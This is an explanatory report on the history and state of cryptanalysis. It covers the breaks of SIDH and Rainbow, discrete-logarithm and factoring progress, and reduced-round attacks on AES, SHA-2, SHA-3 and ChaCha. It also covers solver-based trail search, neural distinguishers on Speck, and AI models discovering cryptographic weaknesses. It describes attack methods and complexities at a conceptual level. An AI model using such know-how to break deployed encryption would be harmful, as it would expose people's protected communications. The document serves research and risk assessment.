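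The broken version of Rainbow was the smallest from the second round. The designers had since enlarged it slightly, but this multiplied the work of the attack by only 2^8. At the two larger sizes in the final round, Beullens's best attacks needed about 2^157 and 2^206 operations, down from 2^177 and 2^226 but still far too many to carry out. Making the middle size the new minimum would have made signatures 2.5 times as long and public keys 4.4 times as large. Rainbow would then have been less efficient than plain Oil and Vinegar, which none of the new attacks seemed to affect.

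### Discrete logarithms in small characteristic

Both of these schemes fell suddenly to attacks that ran on ordinary computers from the start. Cryptography based on discrete logarithms in certain finite fields became insecure more gradually, over several months in 2013.

The elements of a field of small characteristic are polynomials whose coefficients come from a tiny number system, such as 0 and 1. Some designers used these fields for pairing-based cryptography, which can, for example, let an email address serve as a public key. The best attacks were versions of index calculus, which here requires polynomials that split into factors of low degree. Attackers found these polynomials by trial and error, and the running time was subexponential, meaning that it grew more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial.

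In early 2013, Antoine Joux, and separately Göloğlu, Granger, McGuire and Zumbrägel, found a way to produce such polynomials systematically. They started from the textbook identity that, in a number system with q elements, x^q − x is the product of x − a for every element a. When q is 3, for example, x³ − x equals x(x − 1)(x − 2) modulo 3. Substituting different fractions for x gives many polynomials that already split completely. By June, Barbulescu, Gaudry, Joux and Thomé had turned this into a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which takes about n^(c log n) steps for an n-bit field, where c is a constant.

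The new method made actual computations much faster. In 2012, a Japanese team needed 148 days on 252 processor cores to solve discrete logarithms in a 923-bit field. In May 2013, Joux solved them in a 6,168-bit field, whose shape suited the new method, in under 550 processor-hours. The following year, Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel solved them in a field that designers had proposed for 128-bit security.

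Nobody has found an equivalent trick for whole numbers, so key exchange modulo a large prime was unaffected. The case shows how quickly others can improve on a theoretical advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) predicts improvements to Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices too, although that attack is still galactic, meaning that its advantage appears only at sizes too large to be practical.

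### Factoring

Factoring has become easier in steps. In 1977, Ron Rivest estimated that a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. In 1994, about 600 volunteers factored it in eight months using the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had devised in 1981.

By then there was a better method. John Pollard had proposed the idea behind the number field sieve in 1988, and others soon extended it to all numbers. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Quantum Woof*, still describe it as the best method for numbers with large prime factors. For a number N, its cost grows roughly as

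exp( (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ).

The corresponding formula for the quadratic sieve is exp( (ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2) ). For a 2,048-bit number, it gives about 2^146 steps, while the formula for the number field sieve gives about 2^117. Both formulas leave out smaller terms, which is why the usual estimate for a 2,048-bit key is 2^112, but they suggest that a single new idea cut the work by a factor of roughly 2^29.

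The last published gain of this kind came in 1993, when Don Coppersmith lowered the constant (64/9)^(1/3) from about 1.923 to 1.902. At 2,048 bits, that saves about one bit of security. In the 33 years since then, progress has come from better software and more hardware. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, gives these figures:

| Number | Bits | Factored | Computing time |
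|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | No | About 900 GPU-years (estimate) |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | No | About a trillion GPU-years (estimate) |

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced the current factoring record, a 270-digit number. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) for this record. In November, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-270, which also has 270 digits but is one bit shorter.

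Factoring records are an imperfect guide to what attackers can do, because they depend on who bothers to try. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take only about three times as much effort, yet no one factored it for another six years. By the estimate in the table, the 2,048 GPUs available for RSA-896 could factor a 1,024-bit key, a size some old devices still use, in a little over five months. The same GPUs would need about 500 million years to factor a 2,048-bit key.

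Breaking RSA may not require factoring. In September 2026, Ferreira reported an attack on "textbook" RSA, which omits the padding that most protocols add to a message (*Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*). The attack was not yet very practical but could be within reach of a state, and it might affect privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare.

### What the age of a problem says about its safety

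Age offered a problem some protection but did not guarantee its security. SIDH was 11 years old when it was broken, and Rainbow was 17. The 2013 advance on discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic came 29 years after the last comparable one, an algorithm that Coppersmith published in 1984.

A problem's age alone is weak evidence that it is hard. As a rough rule, if all anyone knows about a problem is that it has gone T years without a major advance, the chance of one in the next t years is about t/(T + t). For SIDH in 2022, this gives about 8% for the following year. For factoring, 33 years after the last published asymptotic gain, it gives 23% for the next decade. The estimate is too high if no better algorithm exists, and it ignores what mathematicians know about the problem. It also assumes a constant pace of research. If AI systems raised the effort tenfold, the next ten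 years would count as a hundred, and the figure for factoring would rise to 75%.

A scheme can also survive for years without being studied by many people who know the mathematics needed to break it. Kani's theorem was already in print when SIDH was proposed, but few people knew both the theorem and the details of the key exchange. The identity behind the 2013 attacks was in standard textbooks on finite fields. The number field sieve draws on nineteenth-century number theory, and Beullens's attack on Rainbow needs little beyond linear algebra and an existing equation solver. In all these cases, the attackers combined known mathematics in a new way. This is a reason to take AI seriously as an attacker, since a model can be trained on the literature of many more fields than any one cryptographer could read. Claude's attack on HAWK also built on an earlier theorem about what a hidden symmetry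 would allow.

Both sudden breaks were preceded by warnings. Castryck and Decru list earlier attacks on SIDH with unusual parameters and on versions that reused keys. Rainbow had been stable from about 2008 until the NIST competition drew new attention to it. Researchers then improved several attacks, the designers enlarged the parameters, and an attack by Beullens cut the security of the smallest version by a further factor of 2^20. The designers argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements, but it was later broken. Partial attacks alone don't reliably predict a break, though, because they also accumulate against schemes that last. Researchers have been publishing attacks on reduced-round AES for more than 20 years.

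Broken candidates alone are a poor guide to the risk to today's standards, because NIST's competitions exist to find weak designs before anyone depends on them. The 47 broken candidates that Fluri and colleagues list come from a pool of 183, nearly all of which NIST did not choose. The total depends on what counts as broken, since the 47 exclude Rainbow, whose smallest version was broken on a laptop. Many of the other 136 received little attention after they were eliminated and may be weaker than they look. The standards have had far more scrutiny. RSA has been public since 1977 and elliptic-curve cryptography since 1985, and no published attack using an ordinary computer breaks either at the recommended sizes.

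Published attacks are also an incomplete record. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. US agencies had mentioned these discoveries three days earlier, and the companies were consulting the government on what to disclose. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that the remedy was to move to those standards faster. Since the move replaces RSA and elliptic curves, the weaknesses probably lie in one or both. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

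## How AES, SHA-2, SHA-3 and ChaCha have held up under decades of attack

SIKE and Rainbow were broken because researchers found ways to exploit their mathematical structure. Symmetric primitives have much less structure, and protect data by scrambling it so many times that an attacker can't find any trace of the input. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of AES, SHA-2, SHA-3 or ChaCha. However, attacks on SHA-2 advanced further in 2026 than in the previous twelve years.

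### How rounds scramble data

AES arranges its 128-bit block in a 4 × 4 grid of bytes. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, shifts the rows, mixes the four bytes of each column, and combines the result with part of the key by XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 elsewhere. Changing one input byte affects four bytes after one round and all 16 after two.

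ChaCha adds, XORs and rotates 32-bit numbers for 20 rounds, without a lookup table. SHA-256, the most widely used member of SHA-2, uses similar operations in 64 shorter steps and mixes in some of the message at each one. SHA-3 applies 24 rounds of simple bit operations to a 1,600-bit state. The message enters only one part of that state, so an attacker never directly controls the rest.

### Following a difference

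Eli Biham and Adi Shamir introduced differential cryptanalysis in 1990. The attacker encrypts pairs of inputs that differ in a chosen way and predicts how they will differ later in the encryption.

Differential cryptanalysis works because the key often cancels out. For example, the inputs 1010 and 1001 differ by 0011. XORing both with the key 0110 gives 1100 and 1111, which also differ by 0011, and the same is true for any other key. The attacker can also calculate exactly how the row shifts and column mixing in AES change a difference, so only the S-box adds uncertainty.

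Suppose a certain input difference produces a certain difference just before the last round in one pair out of a million, far more often than chance would. The attacker collects several million pairs, guesses part of the last round's key, and uses the guess to undo that round. The predicted difference turns up several times if the guess is right and hardly ever if it is wrong.

The designers of AES built it to resist differential cryptanalysis. For any difference entering the S-box, each possible output difference occurs for at most 4 of the 256 byte values, or one in 64. The designers also proved that a difference must pass through at least 25 S-boxes in any four rounds. It passes through exactly 25 when it starts in one byte, spreads to four and then to 16, and shrinks back to four. The chance that a pair of inputs follows any one path through four rounds is therefore at most (1/64)^25,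 or 2^-150. Since there are only 2^128 possible blocks, an attacker would not expect to find even one pair that follows a given path.

Hash functions have no secret key, so the attacker can choose both messages and watch every step. The attacker tries to find a collision, which is two different messages with the same hash, by introducing a difference between them that later cancels out. The attacker can choose message bits that force the early steps to go as planned, and relies on luck only for the later ones.

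### The records

The table below gives the best published key-recovery and collision attacks. The attacks on AES, SHA-256 and ChaCha date from 2026, and the one on SHA-3 dates from 2022. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini) gives the attack on AES, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues) gives the one on SHA-256, and *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing* (Wang, Ding and colleagues) gives the one on ChaCha. *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li) lists the records for SHA-3.

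| Standard | Full rounds | Rounds attacked | Time | Data | Year | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 2^89 to 2^91 | 2^105 chosen blocks | 2026 | No, but 6 rounds are practical |
| SHA-256 (collisions) | 64 | 38 | 2^104 | None | 2026 | No, but 35 steps are practical |
| SHA-3 (SHAKE128 collisions) | 24 | 6 | 2^123.5 | None | 2022 | No, but 5 rounds are practical |
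| ChaCha20 | 20 | 7.5 | 2^242 (2^142 for 7 rounds) | About 2^127 blocks for 7 rounds | 2026 | No, but 5 rounds are practical |

The data figure for ChaCha comes from the 2025 attack that Wang and colleagues sped up. It is close to the 2^128 blocks that one key can produce.

Attacks reach further into the hash functions when the goal is to find a preimage, an input with a given hash. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches 47 steps of SHA-256, two more than the previous record. For SHA-3, attacks that need barely less computation than brute force reach up to nine rounds. Neither the SHA-256 nor the SHA-3 attacks are remotely practical.

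### Why AES attacks stop at seven rounds

At a trillion steps a second, the best attacks published before 2026 would break five rounds of AES (2^16 steps) instantly, six (2^40) in about a second, and seven (2^99) in 20 billion years. The sixth round multiplies the number of steps by 2^24 and the seventh by 2^59.

The seven-round attack exploits a property of four rounds. An attacker takes 256 inputs that differ only in their first byte, runs them through four rounds, and records the first byte of each result. Just 25 bytes of internal data determine this list, so at most 2^200 of the 2^2048 conceivable lists can occur. The attacker tabulates the possible lists in advance, guesses enough key bytes to strip away the round before these four and the two rounds after them, and looks up the resulting list. A wrong guess almost always gives a list not in the table.

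A table of 2^200 lists is useless against a 128-bit key, which takes only 2^128 trials to guess. Researchers therefore spent years shrinking the table by restricting the attack to pairs whose differences follow a certain path. In 2013, *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, reduced the whole attack to 2^99 steps. An AI-discovered shortcut then removed the need to guess one key byte, which gave the 2026 figure in the report's table. The attack still needs 2^105 blocks of data, which is the larger obstacle. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that transmitting them at a terabyte a second would take 20 trillion years.

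Attackers first reached seven rounds of AES-128 in 2000, with a method that used nearly all of the 2^128 possible blocks, according to tables in Sun, List and Zhang's *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (2026). In the 26 years since, they have found versions of the attack that need far fewer resources, but have not extended this kind of key recovery to an eighth round. For AES-192 and AES-256, which have 12 and 14 rounds, the best attacks reach nine. *Finding the Keys to the Kingdom*, from Nanyang Technological University, describes an attack on eight rounds of AES-128, but it applies when AES is used in a hash function and does not recover keys.

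### The biclique attack on full AES

In 2011, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that takes about 2^126.2 operations instead of 2^128. The attacker still tests every key, but sorts the keys into groups, called bicliques, that share parts of the calculation. Each test takes a little over a quarter of the work of a full encryption.

At a trillion keys a second, the attack would cut the time needed from 11 billion billion years to about 3 billion billion. It would also need 2^88 blocks encrypted under the target key. Aumasson (2020) concluded in *Too Much Crypto* that the attack would actually take more resources than brute force, because the usual operation counts leave out overheads such as slow memory access. Other researchers showed that the technique works on any cipher that repeats a round, so it does not reveal a weakness particular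 to AES.

### SHA-2 in 2026

Aumasson also wrote in 2020 that cryptanalysts seemed to have given up on finding collisions in SHA-256. The record of 31 steps dated from 2013, but nobody produced an actual collision at that length until 2024. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes that result.

In February 2026, *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) extended the attacks to 37 steps, using computer search for work that researchers had previously done by hand. In May, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues) made 35-step collisions practical. The 38-step attack followed in June, in a paper that also estimated the complexity of a 36-step attack at only 2^58, within reach of a well-funded team.

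The margin against collisions shrank from 33 steps to 26 in about four months. The computation required still rises steeply, from 2^58 at 36 steps to 2^104 at 38, and the June method fails at 39. But better search tools revived a line of attack that experts had thought was finished, which is a reason to expect AI to make more progress on SHA-2 than on the other three standards.

### Why MD5 and SHA-1 fell

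MD5 and SHA-1 were once as widely trusted as SHA-256 is now. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for MD5 in 2004 and a collision attack on the full SHA-1 in 2005. The Flame malware used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as Microsoft software. Researchers did not produce an actual SHA-1 collision until 2017, when they used a refined version of the 2005 attack.

MD5 and SHA-1 mixed the message in too simply. MD5 uses each of the 16 words in a message block four times, in different orders. SHA-1 expands the 16 words into 80 using only XOR and rotation, so an attacker can calculate exactly where any difference will appear in the expanded words. SHA-256's expansion also uses addition, and whether a carry spreads a difference depends on the words' values. SHA-256 also changes two of its eight internal words at each step, while SHA-1 changes one of five. The older functions have shorter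 outputs too, so brute force finds a collision in about 2^64 trials for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1, compared with 2^128 for SHA-256.

The fall of SHA-1 also shows how quickly a security margin can disappear. At the start of 2005, the best published attack, by Vincent Rijmen and Elisabeth Oswald, reached 53 of SHA-1's 80 steps. Within weeks, Wang's team announced an attack on all 80. Their method was so much better that it eliminated a margin of 27 steps, about the same as SHA-256 now has against collisions.

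Practical attacks on MD5 only produce collisions. There is still no practical way to find an input with a given hash, 34 years after MD5's publication.

### Aumasson's case that language models will not break these standards

In July 2026, three days after Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES, Aumasson argued in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that language models won't break any established cryptographic scheme. Aumasson, who co-designed the BLAKE family of hash functions, gave five reasons why symmetric designs in particular are safe.

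The first concerns the frameworks around the primitives, such as GCM, which applies a block cipher to long messages. Cryptographers have proved that these frameworks are secure if the primitive inside is. Such proofs can be wrong, as KINDI's was. In 2012, researchers found an error in GCM's proof, eight years after its publication, and could repair it only by weakening the guarantee slightly. In 2018, other researchers forged messages in OCB2, an international standard with a published proof. Aumasson had language models check EUROCRYPT 2026 papers, and the models found problems in most of the proofs, although the theorems may still be true. Researchers have checked GCM and SHA-3's framework much more than a new paper, so the argument is sound for them. AI may well find more cases like OCB2 among less-studied schemes.

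Aumasson's most persuasive point is that symmetric primitives give an attacker no mathematical structure to reason about. ChaCha and BLAKE3 combine XOR with addition, and each operation disrupts patterns that the other preserves. Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, compares designing a symmetric cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement.

AES is a partial exception. Its S-box treats each byte as an element of a number system with 256 members, takes the reciprocal, and then applies a simple further step. Taking reciprocals preserves the cross-ratio, which for four numbers a, b, c and d is (a−c)(b−d) divided by (a−d)(b−c). For example, it is 8/5 for 1, 2, 3 and 6, and also for their reciprocals, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Adding the same key to all four values does not change it either, so an attacker can compare values on both sides of the S-box without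 knowing the key. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this to speed up the seven-round attack, and wrote that its usefulness for such attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined". Anthropic's model had exploited the same algebra. The relation holds for single bytes but breaks down when AES mixes a column, so it reduced the work needed for an existing attack without extending the attack to another round.

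Aumasson also argues that nearly all attacks on symmetric primitives are forms of differential cryptanalysis, and that researchers have studied it so thoroughly that a model is unlikely to find a new class of attack. The best attack on AES fits this description only loosely, since it combines a differential path with a large table. One early result supports Aumasson's prediction. In a log published by Anthropic (2026), its model was instructed to invent a new family of attack on AES but produced an improvement to an attack from 2013. However, familiar differential methods with better search have reduced SHA-256's margin by seven steps, so an attacker may not need a new class.

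A weaker reason is that the work is empirical. Cryptanalysts often find a bias by experiment without knowing why it exists, and Aumasson thinks that having to design, run and interpret experiments makes a model's task harder. But models can already do all three, and they can run many more experiments than a person. The field is also becoming less dependent on trial and error. *Improved Cryptanalysis of ChaCha* (Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo, 2025) reports that theoretical analysis of ChaCha had never outperformed plain experiments until the paper introduced a better way to calculate the approximations used in attacks. The number of operations needed to attack seven rounds fell from 2^238 in 2016 to 2^148 with the new method.

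AES, SHA-2, SHA-3 and ChaCha have withstood thousands of hours of attack, most of it unpublished because it failed. Even so, analysts can miss simple facts for a long time. Leurent and Pernot found that the procedure AES-128 uses to derive its round keys splits into four independent calculations, which nobody had described in more than 20 years of analysis. The discovery helped explain an attack on mixFeed, a competition candidate built from AES, but did not threaten AES itself.

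### Hash functions with clean algebra

Aumasson makes an exception for hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs, such as Poseidon. These proofs let someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, and some blockchains rely on them. The prover must express the calculation as equations over a large number system. SHA-256 needs tens of thousands of equations because it works on individual bits, while Poseidon needs a few hundred because it uses additions, multiplications and a small power such as x^5.

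An attacker gets the same short list of equations. Each round multiplies the degree of the polynomial that describes the output by five, so ten rounds give a degree of about ten million, and the designers rely on this growth to make the equations too hard to solve. Anyone who found a better way to solve them, or a choice of inputs that kept the degree low, could break the function without tracking how differences between inputs spread through the rounds. This is much closer to the mathematics of public-key cryptography and gives an AI mathematician more to work with than AES does.

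Structure can also mislead designers. Aumasson cites VSH, a hash function based on arithmetic like that of RSA. Its designers proved that collisions are hard to find if a problem related to factoring is hard, but VSH turned out to be weak against preimage attacks.

### How many rounds are enough

In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson argued that the standards have more rounds than they need. Designers choose a high number so that their entry survives a competition, and nobody lowers it afterwards. SHA-3's designers raised the number of rounds from 18 to 24 because of an attack that would have taken 2^1024 operations. Aumasson proposed nine rounds for AES-128, eight for ChaCha and ten for SHA-3, which would make them about 1.1, 2.5 and 2.4 times as fast.

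*6 years after too much crypto* (2025), a post on Aumasson's blog, reviewed these proposals and found that all had survived. But the number of operations needed to attack six rounds of ChaCha had fallen from 2^127 to 2^57, although the attack still needs about two billion gigabytes of output. The best attack now comes within half a round of breaking an eight-round ChaCha. Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers eight rounds too risky.

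Others have wanted more rounds. In 2009, Bruce Schneier called for 16 rounds in AES-128 and 28 in AES-256 after researchers found an attack on the full AES-256 that took about 2^99.5 steps. The attack assumed that the victim used four keys related in a way the attacker had chosen, so it did not threaten properly designed systems, which generate keys independently.

Aumasson's estimate of the risk from known attacks has held up well, but spare rounds protect against unknown ones and add little delay. Removing the tenth round of AES-128 would save about a tenth of the encryption time, which hardly matters on processors with built-in AES hardware. ChaCha's twelve extra rounds take longer, but most users would never notice them, whereas replacing a broken cipher across the internet would take years.

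## What solvers and neural networks achieved before language models

Much of the work behind the attacks on AES and SHA-2 consists of tracking how a difference between two inputs changes over dozens of steps, and finding the most likely path among an enormous number. Since about 2011, cryptanalysts have used general-purpose solvers, programs that businesses also use for planning, for much of this search. Since 2019, they have also trained neural networks to spot patterns in the output of weakened ciphers, which directly tests whether AI can break a cipher by learning from data.

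### Turning a cipher into a problem for a solver

A solver takes a list of unknowns and a list of rules and looks for values that satisfy every rule. In a satisfiability (SAT) solver, each unknown is true or false. The analyst states that c is the XOR of a and b by forbidding the four combinations in which an odd number of the three bits are 1. SMT solvers also accept rules about whole words, such as a 32-bit addition. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) uses inequalities between sums, with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers, and minimizes or maximizes a chosen total. Constraint programming allows more varied rules, such as a table of permitted combinations.

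The solver finds values that fit, proves that none exist, or runs out of time. In differential cryptanalysis, the values usually describe a trail, which lists the differences that a pair of inputs should have after each step. A proof that no values fit is also useful. In the MILP searches of *MIFA* (2026), which improves attacks that disturb a chip while it encrypts, an "infeasible" result means that no pair can follow the trail.

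Solvers' running times are hard to predict. *Cryptanalysis of Gleeok-128* (2025) reports a calculation that took under a second with a MILP solver and about 46 seconds with a SAT solver.

### Counting active S-boxes

Mouha, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, showed how little the solver needs to know. They replaced each byte of the difference with a flag that is 1 if the byte differs between the two inputs and 0 if it doesn't. An S-box is active if its flag is 1. AES's column mixing guarantees that if any of a column's bytes differ, at least five of its four input and four output bytes do. With flags x₁ to x₈ and an extra unknown d that is 1 when the column is active, the rules are

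x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈ ≥ 5d, and d ≥ xᵢ for each i.

The solver then minimises the number of active S-boxes, with one more rule to exclude the case where nothing differs. The program that writes these rules for AES fits on about a page, and the solver needed at most 0.4 seconds for any number of rounds up to 14. Since an active S-box passes a given difference with probability at most 2^-6, each minimum count sets an upper limit on the probability of any single trail.

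| Rounds of AES | Fewest active S-boxes | Highest possible trail probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2^-6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2^-30 |
| 3 | 9 | 2^-54 |
| 4 | 25 | 2^-150 |
| 7 | 34 | 2^-204 |
| 10 | 55 | 2^-330 |

The jump at four rounds confirms what AES's designers had proved by hand. Each active column in the first mixing accounts for at least five active S-boxes in rounds one and two, and each active column in the third mixing does the same for rounds three and four. For any active column in the second mixing, the row shifts bring its four input bytes from four different columns of the first mixing and send its four output bytes to four different columns of the third. At least five of those eight bytes are active, so the first and third mixings have at least five active columns between them. With at least five active S-boxes for each of these columns, the four rounds have at least 25.

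For AES the solver only reproduced a known proof, but most ciphers have no proof that simple. Mouha and colleagues also analysed Enocoro-128v2, a stream cipher that scrambles its starting state for 96 rounds. The solver took 53 seconds to show that 38 rounds are enough to stop differential cryptanalysis. The researchers estimated that an inexperienced programmer could set up the same analysis for another cipher in about half an hour.

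### What the bound leaves open

The limit of 2^-150 applies to a single trail, but an attacker cares only about the differences at the start and the end, which many trails can share. Mouha and colleagues assume, as is usual, that the probability of the best trail is a good estimate of the total probability. It would take about four million trails as probable as the best one, all with the same start and end differences, to bring the total over four rounds to 2^-128.

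The bound also assumes that both inputs are encrypted under the same key. If the attacker can also choose a difference between two keys, that difference can cancel differences in the data and leave fewer S-boxes active. The search for such trails in AES is now a standard problem for testing solvers, and *Proceedings of the 2025 XCSP3 Competition* (2025) includes it, with extra flags for the bytes of the key.

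The bound also doesn't cover attacks that don't depend on a single trail through the whole cipher, such as the table-based attacks on seven rounds of AES-128. A designer who relied only on the solver might have chosen only four or five rounds.

### Collision search

Automated search has mattered most for hash functions. In 2006, Christophe De Cannière and Christian Rechberger automated the search for SHA-1 trails, which Xiaoyun Wang's team had built by hand, and found a collision for 64 of the function's 80 steps. Their method did not carry over directly to SHA-2, where a trail that looks sound often contains contradictory conditions. In *Finding SHA-2 Characteristics* (2011), Mendel, Nad and Schläffer presented the first tool to find complex SHA-2 trails automatically, and used it to produce a collision for 27 steps of SHA-256.

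*Collisions on SHA-2* (Li, 2024) divides a collision attack into three tasks: choosing which parts of the message will differ, finding a trail in which those differences cancel, and finding two messages that follow the trail. The older tool for finding trails had reached a bottleneck, so Li and two colleagues rebuilt the trail search to use a SAT/SMT solver, according to an abstract published by IACR (2024), the cryptologists' research association. The new tool found a 39-step collision for a version of SHA-256 in which the attacker also chooses the starting state. The real function fixes that state, so this does not count as an ordinary collision.

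The records of 2026 came from improving the other parts of the process. For the February attack, Zhang and colleagues automated the choice of message differences. For the 35-step collisions in May, Li and colleagues took a pattern of nine differing message words from the attacks with a free starting state and used the solver to find the trail. Shifting the pattern by one or two positions gave theoretical attacks on one or two more steps. Shifting it by a third position made success in the steps that the attacker cannot control too unlikely, until the better search in June solved this problem.

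The same tools extended attacks on SHA-512, the larger member of the SHA-2 family, to more of its 80 steps. *New Collision Attacks on Round-Reduced SHA-512* (2025) raised the practical record from 28 steps to 29, and the May attack raised it to 35. In June, Li and colleagues reached 39 steps with an attack that would take 2^178 operations, compared with 2^256 for brute force.

### Why a solver cannot return an AES key

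In principle, the same solvers could search for the key itself. The analyst writes the whole encryption as a formula, fills in a few known plaintexts and their ciphertexts, and leaves the key bits unknown. Any solution is then a working key. This approach succeeds against weak ciphers. Mouha and colleagues cite attacks on Bivium A, a cut-down stream cipher, in which a SAT solver recovered the internal state in 21 seconds and a MILP solver took several hours.

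A SAT solver guesses a value for one unknown, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It is fast when contradictions appear early, because each one rules out a huge number of keys. Encrypting a block with AES-128 takes 200 S-box operations, including those used to calculate the round keys, and every ciphertext bit depends on every key bit. The solver therefore finds few contradictions until it has guessed nearly the whole key, and ends up trying keys one by one, with more work per key than an ordinary search.

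Eliminating the intermediate unknowns leaves equations far too long to write down. Aumasson notes that the equations for a good symmetric design should have the highest possible degree and a large share of all possible terms. For 128 key bits, that means around 2^127 terms in the equation for a single output bit.

Trail search avoids this difficulty because the key cancels out of the differences. In the four-round AES program by Mouha and colleagues, the solver has to choose 0 or 1 for only 32 unknowns. No theorem guarantees that solvers will always fail to find keys, but faster versions of today's solvers would mostly help people find better trails.

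### Gohr's neural distinguishers

In a book reissued in 2015, Bruce Schneier wrote that neural networks suit structured environments but not the "seemingly random world of cryptography". Aron Gohr, of Germany's federal information security office, tested this claim on Speck32/64, a cipher the NSA published in 2013. Speck32/64 encrypts 32-bit blocks under a 64-bit key in 22 rounds of addition, rotation and XOR.

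Gohr's network receives two ciphertexts and has to tell whether their plaintexts differ in one particular bit or are unrelated. Half the examples are of each kind. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, reports that Gohr trained on ten million examples and measured accuracy on fresh sets of a million. For five to seven rounds, training a useful network took a few minutes on one graphics card. Training failed at eight rounds until Gohr started from a network that already handled fewer rounds and used about 100 times as much data.

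Speck32/64's blocks are so small that a computer can calculate the exact probability of every output difference. *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (Gohr, 2019) used the full table of these probabilities as its benchmark. The last column below uses the rule that detecting an edge of ε takes about 1/ε² trials.

| Rounds (of 22) | Accuracy of the difference table | Accuracy of the network | Trials needed to notice the network's edge |
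|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 5 |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 12 |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 74 |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 5,100 |

The network was more accurate than a table containing all the information about the output differences, a result few cryptographers would have expected. But its accuracy fell towards 50% almost as fast as the table's.

Gohr then used the seven-round network to recover keys from 11-round Speck. The first round adds no difficulty for the attacker, because Speck mixes in no key until after that round's addition. A two-round trail found by ordinary cryptanalysis covers the next two rounds, the network covers seven more, and the attacker guesses the last round's key. To strengthen the faint signal, the attacker flips plaintext bits that don't affect the two-round trail, which turns one good pair into a batch of them.

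The attacker can also use wrong guesses to find better ones, because the network's score depends on which bits of the guessed key are wrong. The attacker therefore needs to try only a small fraction of the possible round keys. On average the attack took 15 minutes on one thread of a desktop processor, equivalent to about 2^38 encryptions, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack.

### What the network had learned

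Gohr showed that the network used more than the difference between the ciphertexts. XORing both ciphertexts with the same random mask leaves their difference unchanged but hides everything else. Networks could distinguish masked pairs from unmasked ones.

*More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) identified the extra information. In Speck, anyone can compute half of the previous round's state without the key, by XORing the two halves of a ciphertext and rotating the result. That half is one of the two numbers added in the last round, so its value affects the carries and therefore which differences the addition can produce. For some common differences, the difference table would accept every pair, while the network consistently rejected a quarter of them, which suggested that it was checking two particular bits.

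The team wrote this check out as explicit rules. Adding the rules to the difference table made it more accurate, but adding them to the network did not improve the network, which had probably already learned them or something equivalent. The rules were closely related to properties of addition that cryptanalysts had already described, though nobody had thought to use that kind of regularity here.

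### Results since 2019

Bao, Guo and colleagues extended the practical neural attack to 13 rounds in *Enhancing Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (2022). They mainly improved a hand-designed part of the attack by finding more plaintext bits that an attacker can flip without disturbing the opening trail. The table below compares the best neural and hand-built attacks, using figures collected in the two papers led by Bao. Trying every key would take 2^64 encryptions.

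| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Hand-built attack (success rate) | Neural attack (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2^46 (not given) | 2^38 (52%) |
| 13 | 2^50.2 (63%) | 2^44.4 (21%) |
| 14 | 2^60.6 (76%) | 2^60.4 (21%) |
| 15 | 2^62.3 (not given) | None |

Neural attacks are clearly faster than hand-built ones at 11 and 13 rounds. At 14 rounds their lower success rate cancels that advantage, and only hand-built attacks reach 15. Bao and colleagues also attacked 14 rounds in about 2^36 encryptions, but that attack requires the victim to use two keys that differ in a chosen way, and it works for only about one key in four million.

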